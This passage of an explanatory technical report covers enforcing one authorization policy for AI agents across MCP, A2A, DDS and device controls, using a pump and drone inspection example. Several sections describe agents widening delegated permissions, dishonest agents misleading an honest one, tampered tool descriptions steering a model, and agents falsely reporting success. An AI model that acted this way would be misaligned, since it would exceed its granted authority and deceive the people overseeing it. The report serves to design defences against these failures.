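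RTI, which sells a competing DDS product, warns that revoking a certificate isn't enough unless the channels opened with it close too. The table of contents in RTI's manual lists revoking and renewing certificates during operation. An RTI engineer proposed a change to the standard itself in June 2025. That proposal, OMG's *Support dynamic certificates and permissions*, was still open when last updated that July.

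Two further settings can undo a withdrawal. *ROS 2 Security*, in the ROS 2 documentation, explains that a participant with faulty security files still starts, but without security, unless the owner has switched on strict enforcement. ROS 2 can also run on Zenoh instead of DDS, with a separate configuration that a tool generates from the SROS2 policy. If the owner edits the policy but doesn't regenerate the configuration, the configuration still reflects the old policy.

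### Old and new versions of MCP side by side

The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, and each request now carries its protocol version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. This leaves fewer places where an outdated permission can persist. But clients and servers upgrade at different times, so a gateway may handle both the old and new versions for months.

The mixture of versions matters most for gateways that enforce policy on headers, because only the new version requires servers to compare the headers with the body. Under the accepted proposal for the headers, gateways should therefore check the version and reject any request with an older version or none. Körbächer recommends adding this check immediately. As a gentler alternative, he suggests sending older traffic through a path that inspects the body. He also suggests setting a date for shutting down the old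 endpoints.

Refusing old versions at pump 3 might cut off a working reporting tool, but accepting them without checking would let anyone with an old client bypass the header rules. Inspecting the body avoids both problems, though it requires keeping two versions of each rule consistent. The client supplies the version number and could misstate it, so this check also relies on the server behind the gateway.

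Authentication has changed with nearly every revision. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, gives this history:

| Version | Rules on authentication |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; each developer decided |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to register |
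| July 2026 | The older registration method deprecated; clients must check which authorization server answered them |

A server written to the March 2025 rules may accept a token meant for another service. The owner's single rule that the drone's token must not work at the pump would then hold on the newer server but fail on the older one. Dhamsania infers that servers from MCP's first year probably rest on outdated assumptions, which is plausible, but he gives no count of servers by version. The newest check is also weaker than it looks in the table, because clients must verify the authorization server's name only if the response includes it, and the specification only recommends that authorization servers include it.

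### Tools that change after approval

Drift can also start with the tool. Suppose the owner approves a ticket tool in May, and its developer changes what it does in June. Security engineers call such a change a rug pull when it is malicious. The agent's permission still lists the same tool name, so checkpoints that look only at names won't detect the change.

A gateway can detect changes to a tool's description or schema by comparing the current definition with a saved copy of the approved one. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft's guidance recommends a registry that pins definitions in this way. MCP also lets a server notify clients when its list of tools changes, but clients have to request these notices, and a dishonest server can withhold them.

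Stored copies slow down corrections too. In the July revision, a server specifies how long clients may keep its tool list and whether shared caches may store it. Körbächer warns that a tampered definition in a shared cache reaches every client until that time runs out, and tool descriptions influence what a model does. If the owner removes the tool that changes pump settings, an agent with an old list can still try to call it, so the server has to refuse the call as well as remove the tool from the list.

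Pinning does not protect against a tool whose behavior changes while its name, description and schema stay the same. For example, the ticket system could start copying attachments to the pump's supplier. Wei and Xiong's effect contracts cover this case only if the operator declares a new version, which makes checkpoints reject the old contract. For a service run by strangers, the owner may have to repeat the original tests from time to time, and will learn of a change only at the next test.

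### When a permission expires in mid-air

Short-lived permissions limit all these delays because they expire without a revocation message. *Workload Identity Revocations*, documentation from Teleport, which sells such credentials, describes revocation as typically unnecessary when credentials are short-lived.

Short token lifetimes reduce availability. Suppose the agent's token lasts ten minutes and the agent renews it every five. If the owner blocks renewal, the agent can keep working for another five to ten minutes, until the token expires. The same happens if the authorization server crashes, because the drone's server cannot distinguish the two events. A shorter lifetime therefore ends a withdrawn permission sooner, but it also reduces how long the inspection can continue during an outage by the same amount.

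Expiry has stopped legitimate work before. Certificates that RTI shipped with one version of its DDS product expired on 16 February 2019, and programs that tried to start with them failed, according to RTI's *Updated 5.3.x Security Files*. Mismatched time zones have also caused trouble, and in 2020 they led the SROS2 developers to set the start of new certificates a day earlier.

A permission that expires while a program is running is harder to handle than one that expired before it started. OMG's *Handling expiration of Permissions or Certificates during operation* (2017) described two options for DDS, letting the programs continue or cutting off their communication, and suggested that each vendor choose. OMG merged the issue with a related one and addressed both in version 1.1 of the standard. If vendors choose differently, the same expired file stops one robot and leaves another running.

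Neither option suits a drone. Under the day-shift restriction, the set of permitted effects in Wei and Xiong's model becomes empty when the shift ends at 14:00. But a drone still in the air then has to hover, return or land, and all three are effects. An empty set is safe only for a machine already at rest. Legged robots have even less room for error. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, warns that a 50-millisecond delay, harmless to a wheeled robot, can make a four-legged one miss a step on stairs and fall, though most of the survey's evidence comes from other kinds of machine. If a permission change cut the operator's link while the robot was climbing, the interruption would last much longer than 50 milliseconds.

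The same problem arises in a plant with any job that must be finished once it has started. Suppose a maintenance agent slows pump 3 for a test, and the agent's permission expires before it restores the pump's speed. A controller that strictly enforced the expiry would refuse the command that restores cooling.

The owner can reduce the conflict by separating permission to start from permission to finish. Permission to start can last minutes, while permission to finish lasts until the machine is in a safe state. It is better to give permission to finish to the drone's server or the pump's controller than to the agent, since the owner may have withdrawn the agent's permission because somebody else was controlling the agent. The server can then bring the drone home by a route the owner has already checked, instead of the straight line that might cross the neighbor's land.

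If the server knows when a permission will expire, it can also refuse to start actions that might not finish by then. For example, if the permission expires when the shift ends at 14:00, and a flight and return take up to twenty minutes, the server refuses any takeoff after 13:40. The server gets no advance notice of a withdrawal at 10:00, so it still needs the landing procedure.

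## Designs for enforcing one policy across protocols

The drone's server can bring the drone home after the owner has withdrawn every permission, but it can't check who will receive the photographs. The gateway that checks the recipient can't land a drone. Because no single component has all the information that a policy needs, engineers have proposed enforcing policies in several places. Most of the proposals use one or more of these designs:

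| Design | What goes in | What the check compares |
|---|---|---|
| Common description of actions | A request in any supported protocol | The action, in a shared vocabulary, with the policy |
| Central gateway | Every tool call the agent makes | The caller, tool and arguments with written rules |
| Signed limits | A request with a chain of signed permissions | Each permission with the one before it, and the request with them all |
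| Limits at the device | The native command and sensor readings | The command with fixed physical limits |
| Generated rules | One written policy | Each system's rules with the policy, before the agent starts |

### A common description of actions

Translating directly between six protocols takes up to 30 one-way translators, since each protocol has five others to translate into. With one shared format, six two-way adapters are enough. Li and colleagues give this saving as a reason to build what they call an Agent Exchange Gateway, which parses a message, rewrites it in the shared format, rebuilds it for the target protocol and checks the result while the system runs. The shared format covers security policies as well as tasks, so an owner could write "no change to plant settings" once and apply it to requests from every protocol with an adapter.

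*CAVA* (2026) describes a shared format for actions that agents take through MCP tools, a web browser or a computer's command line. Each action becomes a record with fixed fields, including the program, the operation, the systems touched, the object affected and whether the action is reversible. Software computes a fingerprint of this record before anyone approves the action. If a supervisor approves a ticket to the maintenance desk and a later component changes the recipient, the new record has a different fingerprint, so the approval no longer matches. *CAVA* acknowledges that the fingerprint doesn't establish whether the agent had the authority to act.

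*Robot Context Protocol (RCP)* (Lee and Lau, 2025) limits a robot's clients to four operations: read, write, execute and subscribe. Clients apply these to named paths, such as the robot's position or its speed limit. Adapters accept requests from MCP, A2A or a dashboard, and another layer converts them into ROS 2 messages. The software rejects values of the wrong type, and access lists restrict what each user or certificate may reach.

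This vocabulary suits the ban on changing settings. Moving a robot is an "execute" and changing its speed limit is a "write", so an inspection agent could have the first permission without the second. But resetting the whole system is also an "execute", so the owner would also need rules for individual paths. The protocol also has separate status messages for accepted and completed commands, which would help with the false reports of success in Ramos Silva and Burke's drone trials.

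The evidence for these designs is thin. Lee and Lau describe how their protocol works but report no tests, and Li and colleagues present only an architecture for their gateway and a list of candidate techniques for building it. Some of those techniques, such as parsing messages with a language model, produce approximate matches. These may be good enough for finding a suitable service, but a checkpoint must determine exactly whether a command is a write.

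The main drawback is maintenance, because somebody has to write each adapter and update it when a protocol changes. The shared vocabulary will change too, and Li and colleagues want it to carry version numbers so that an update can't silently alter the meaning of a request. Every rule also depends on the adapters. If the pump's adapter records a write as a read, the checkpoint will approve it even if the policy itself is correct. A program that can already send ROS 2 messages directly can also bypass the adapter.

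### A gateway that checks every tool call

A central gateway puts one checkpoint in front of the agent's tools without changing the protocols. Microsoft described such a product, the Agent Governance Toolkit, in April 2026, when it was in public preview. The toolkit sits between an MCP client and its servers and scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model receives them. When the agent calls a tool, the toolkit checks the call against written rules and allows it, refuses it or requires approval. It then inspects the server's response before passing it back.

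The toolkit evaluates one call at a time, so it doesn't detect when a series of individually harmless calls is harmful together. Microsoft planned to add rules for whole workflows. At pump 3, if the rules allowed both tools, the toolkit could let an agent photograph the pump house and then attach the photograph to a question on a public support forum. To prevent this, the owner would have to forbid one of the tools or limit its arguments.

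Google's Agent Gateway works on network traffic. According to Google Cloud's *Delegate authorization with Service Extensions*, it can apply rules to the caller's identity and the request's headers, and it parses MCP messages so that a rule can name particular tools. For decisions too complex for such rules, it can send the request to a separate service and wait for an answer. Google's sample settings give the service one second to answer and refuse the request if the check fails. An owner can also test access rules in a dry-run mode without enforcing them.

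One sample configuration in the documentation sends only JSON and text to the service that inspects content, so an image file that the agent uploads would skip inspection. When the gateway calls an owner-built service, it encrypts the connection but doesn't validate the service's certificate. Google therefore tells owners to keep the service inside their own network, since an impostor elsewhere could approve anything.

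A gateway also requires other people to trust its operator. If the pump's supplier runs the gateway, the plant's owner may want proof that the gateway applied the agreed rules. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes an open-source gateway that checks calls inside a sealed part of a processor. The processor signs a statement identifying the program and policy it loaded there, and the gateway signs a record of its decisions. Outsiders can check both without trusting the operator.

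This proves which policy the gateway loaded, but not that the policy was right. The records also don't cover what the tool did after the gateway. Siddique adds that the protection depends on the attacker not having physical access, because researchers have extracted the signing keys from fully patched machines with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

The delay a gateway adds depends mostly on where the rules are stored. *Bounded Agents* reports median times of 0.083 to 0.091 milliseconds for a full check on a busy computer, but this excludes network trips, fetching the policy from a remote server and saving the records. A gateway that has to do all three will take longer, though a technician waiting for a language model probably wouldn't notice. Availability is a more serious problem, because a gateway outage stops every agent behind it. The pump's MCP server also composes its Modbus command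 after the gateway has finished checking, so an error in that command goes unnoticed unless another checkpoint follows.

### Signed limits that can only shrink

An agent can carry its permissions in a signed token instead of having a gateway look them up. According to *AIP* (2026), the idea that a holder can narrow its own token comes from macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, but nobody can remove them.

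Macaroons achieve this with HMAC, a standard function that combines a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key, and nobody can work backward from the code to the key. The pump's server starts with a secret key K and an identifier for the token, and each caveat adds one step:

- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "pump 3 only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "until 14:00")

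The technician's software receives s₀, adds both caveats and gives the agent the identifier, the text of the caveats and s₂. The agent could add a third caveat by using s₂ as the next key. It would need s₁ to drop the time limit, and it can't calculate s₁ from s₂. When the agent makes a request, the server repeats the calculation from K, compares the final code with the one the agent sent and checks the request against every caveat.

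The weakness of this scheme is that checking a macaroon requires the secret key, and anyone with the key can also issue new tokens. *Vouchsafe* (2026) contrasts macaroons with Biscuit tokens, which use public-key signatures, so a device can check a token offline without being able to create one. *AIP* describes macaroons as a good fit inside a single organization where all the checkers are trusted, and proposes its own tokens for agents that work across MCP and A2A. Checking one of its tokens took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

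*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) shows that a shared key does not prove that a permission is still the one the user granted. In its experiment, agents that passed work along a chain protected their messages with one key. A valid message authentication code proved only that some holder of the key had produced the message. The receiver accepted a permission that an agent in the middle had widened, because it never compared that permission with the previous one. Stronger designs would keep the originator's signature, sign every step, or use permissions that an agent in the middle can only reduce.

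Two draft standards from 2026 include the missing comparison. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that list the tools an agent may use and the arguments it may pass to them. At pump 3, this could limit a ticket tool to the maintenance desk's address, which an ordinary "create tickets" scope can't do. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) puts the chain of permissions in a message header. The receiver must check every link and reject the whole chain if any link widens the scope, loosens a condition or extends the expiry time.

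Comparing each link only with its neighbor can still go wrong. In *NostrAgent* (2026), a list of resources may only shrink from one link to the next, but an empty list means "no restriction". If the owner's link names pump 3, the next link has an empty list, and the last link names pump 7, every comparison between neighbors succeeds even though the restriction to pump 3 has been lost. Macaroons avoid this because the server checks the request against every caveat in the chain. Other designs could do the same by allowing only what every link permits.

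Agents in the middle of a chain can read a macaroon's caveats but don't have the key to verify them. *CAPMAS* (2026) points out that two dishonest agents could therefore mislead an honest one between them about the earlier limits, so that it passes on more authority than it intended. The honest agent could protect itself by adding a caveat stating which limits it relied on. It could also ask an independent party to verify the token, but the extra network trip would cancel much of the benefit of working offline.

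Withdrawing permission is similarly difficult. Niyikiza's tokens can be checked without contacting whoever issued them, so a checker that relies on the token alone can't learn that the owner has changed the policy. *AGENTCAP* (2026) instead checks the signature, the narrowing and revocation at every link, and never reuses an earlier "valid" result. This works only if the checker can get an up-to-date list of revocations.

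At the plant, signed limits protect the route only as far as the pump's MCP server. The server has to apply the limits itself because ordinary Modbus can't carry a token. Signed limits also can't correct a permission that was too broad when the owner issued it.

### Limits at the device

A limit at the device applies to every command, whether it comes from the agent, a technician or an intruder. One example is an interlock, a mechanism that prevents an action under dangerous conditions, such as a relay that keeps pump 3 from starting while its inlet valve is closed. Another is a geofence in the drone's autopilot. These limits don't depend on how the policy is translated into MCP or A2A, because they act on the final command or on the machine itself.

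IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial security, applies a related idea to networks. Engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones and define the permitted connections between zones, called conduits. The pump's controller could be in one zone and the agent's MCP servers in another, with a conduit that passes only the reads needed for an inspection. The smaller Polish heat plant had no effective boundary of this kind on its mobile connection.

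Physical processes also need faster decisions than an agent can make. For example, a relay must stop an overheating motor without waiting for a language model to read the temperature and choose a tool. Li and colleagues cite a prototype that controlled networked robots through MCP and spent much of the total time interpreting requests and calling tools. They conclude that time-critical control should stay on a separate path with predictable timing that engineers can verify.

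In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies took a similar position in joint principles for AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise against relying on language models for safety decisions, and ask operators to keep people in charge and have failsafes so that a fault in the AI doesn't disrupt critical operations.

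Device limits can fail too, as they did when attackers rewrote the programs of American controllers in 2026. Anyone who can rewrite a controller's program can remove a limit that exists only in that program, so an owner should put the most important limits in a separate safety controller or a physical mechanism. These cost money, take engineering time, and are slow to change. They may also block a legitimate repair in conditions the designer didn't expect.

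Even a perfect interlock enforces only part of the policy. It can keep the pump's speed below a safe maximum, but it has no information about the owner's rule that the agent must not change the speed at all, or about the report's recipient.

### Rules generated from one written policy

The other designs work only if the rules at each checkpoint are correct. With six protocols, an engineer may have to write the same restriction six times, and each copy can contain a different mistake. A program could instead generate all the rules from one written policy. Language models make this practical for policies in ordinary language, but the method is not yet reliable. Palumbo and colleagues' translations of an airline's policy, for example, were imperfect.

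It is safer to refer any disagreement between generated versions of a policy to its owner than to choose the majority answer. Most failures in the airline test had the same cause, so a majority of versions could share a mistake. The owner may also find that the original policy was ambiguous.

Formal checking can find disagreements without waiting for an agent to run into them. Let P(s) mean that the owner's policy permits situation s, and G(s) that the generated rule permits it. A solver searches for a situation that satisfies

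G(s) ∧ ¬P(s),

which the gateway would allow and the owner forbids. If the solver proves that none exists, the generated rule is no looser than the policy. Searching for P(s) ∧ ¬G(s) finds legitimate work that the rule would block. In both cases the solver returns a concrete example, such as "read pump 3's vibration at 15:00", which an owner can judge without understanding the formula.

A comparison test puts the same requests to the running systems and compares their decisions. Take the six effects at pump 3 from earlier, and test each at 5:59, 6:00, 13:59 and 14:00. This gives 24 cases, on either side of both ends of the day shift. Now assume that the gateway's rules are right except that it reads the shift in universal time, at a plant whose clocks are two hours ahead. It will permit work from 8:00 to 16:00 local time:

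| Local time | Owner's policy | Gateway | Cases that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5:59 | Refuses all six effects | Refuses all six | 0 |
| 6:00 | Permits three | Refuses all six | 3 |
| 13:59 | Permits three | Permits the same three | 0 |
| 14:00 | Refuses all six | Permits three | 3 |

The test finds six wrong decisions. If the engineer had tested everything at noon, the gateway would have passed. A solver might also have missed the error, because it works on a model of the gateway, and whoever built the model may have assumed the clock used local time. Formal checking covers every situation in a model, while a comparison test covers some situations in the real system, so an owner has good reason to use both. Google's dry-run mode suits comparison tests because the owner can try access rules without interrupting anyone's work.

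When a test finds that an action was refused but should have been permitted, the owner has to decide whether to loosen the rule. *Bounded Agents* separates three causes of such refusals, which are software faults, policies that made the job impossible, and genuine conflicts between security and usefulness. In its own evaluation, it corrected only the first two. This is sensible because an engineer who corrects every refusal will gradually remove the policy.

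Another option is to skip translating the policy into rules. Google's gateway can pass a request to an engine that checks it against constraints written in ordinary language. The owner then doesn't have to compare generated rules with the policy, but the engine has to interpret the policy at each request, and there is no fixed rule for a solver to examine. For "report only to the maintenance department", a list of addresses is easier to test. The engine seems better suited to restrictions such as "leave out personal information", where nobody can list every case in advance.

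### Central or local enforcement

These designs differ in where the decision is made. The best argument for a central gateway is that owners sometimes change an agent's permissions. When the owner of pump 3 withdrew the agent's permissions at 10:00, the pump's controller kept accepting commands until 10:45. If every request had passed through one gateway with the current policy, all three tools could have stopped together. A central gateway can also count two agents' flights against one limit, and its log records what an agent did with all its tools. The owner can also change the rules for old equipment without touching the controllers.

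Supporters of local enforcement reply that a permission should arrive with the request. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* argues that systems that decide access by identity leave agents with standing authority that others can misuse, as in the confused deputy problem. It makes this criticism of Cedar, one of the rule languages Microsoft's toolkit accepts. It also objects that such systems require a policy decision on every request. An agent that narrows its own token doesn't have to wait for a server's answer.

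Speed is a weak reason to choose either a gateway or a local checkpoint for a half-hour inspection. How each behaves when the connection to the central service fails matters more. If the gateway then refuses everything, it strands a drone in mid-air, and if it permits everything, it no longer enforces the policy. A local checkpoint keeps working through the outage but may apply an outdated policy.

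The choice can therefore differ for each restriction. The site boundary rarely changes and matters most when the network is down, so the drone should enforce it. The list of people who may receive a report changes often, and a late report does little harm, so the gateway can enforce it and fail closed. Withdrawing an agent's permissions requires both approaches. The gateway stops new requests immediately, and short-lived tokens limit how long the agent can keep using any route that bypasses the gateway.

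### The pump inspection in a combined design

Before the agent starts work, the owner's software generates rules for the gateway, the drone's server and the pump's server. An engineer runs the 24 comparison cases and corrects the time zone. The filter on the pump's serial line is simpler, with hand-written rules that allow the listed reads for pump 3 and refuse everything else.

At 13:00 the technician asks for the inspection. The authorization server issues a signed permission, valid until 14:00, for three effects: reading the pump's vibration, photographing the pump from inside the site, and sending a report to the maintenance desk. When the agent asks for the vibration reading, the gateway checks the signature and the arguments, and an adapter records the action in the common format. The pump's server then sends a Modbus read, which the serial filter allows. If the server had sent a write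 by mistake, the filter would have blocked it.

The drone's server checks that the target is inside the fence and that a twenty-minute flight can finish before the permission expires. The autopilot has its own copy of the fence, in case a command arrives by another route. After takeoff, the server keeps the authority to land the drone, even if the owner cancels the job.

The photographs show a leaking seal, so the inspection agent asks the maintenance department's scheduling agent to book a repair. Because a permission can only shrink as it is passed on, the inspection agent can't pass on a right to book repairs that it never had. The owner has to add "request a repair of pump 3" to the original permission. The scheduling agent can then check that the request is allowed and decide under its own rules whether to make the booking. If the same request also asks for a higher speed limit, nothing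 in the signed chain authorizes that change. This protection works only if the scheduling agent checks the chain before using its own, wider credentials.

Finally, the agent files its report. The gateway reads the whole request, confirms that the maintenance desk is the only recipient, and sends the ticket system a new request built from the fields it has checked.

| Restriction | Main enforcement | Backup | What could still go wrong |
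|---|---|---|---|
| Change no settings | Gateway refuses tools that write settings | Filter on the pump's serial line | Someone changes the controller through a connection behind the filter |
| Day shift only | Signed permission that expires at 14:00 | Gateway's own clock | Both clocks have the same error |
| Drone stays on site | Drone's server | Fence in the autopilot | The automatic return route crosses the boundary |
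| Report only to maintenance | Gateway checks the ticket's recipient | None | The ticket system forwards the report |

The last restriction has no backup because no physical device can stop a report the way one can stop a pump or a drone. An accurate effect contract for the ticket system would let the gateway refuse the call. Without that contract, the owner can file a harmless test ticket with an attachment and ask the pump's supplier whether the attachment arrived.
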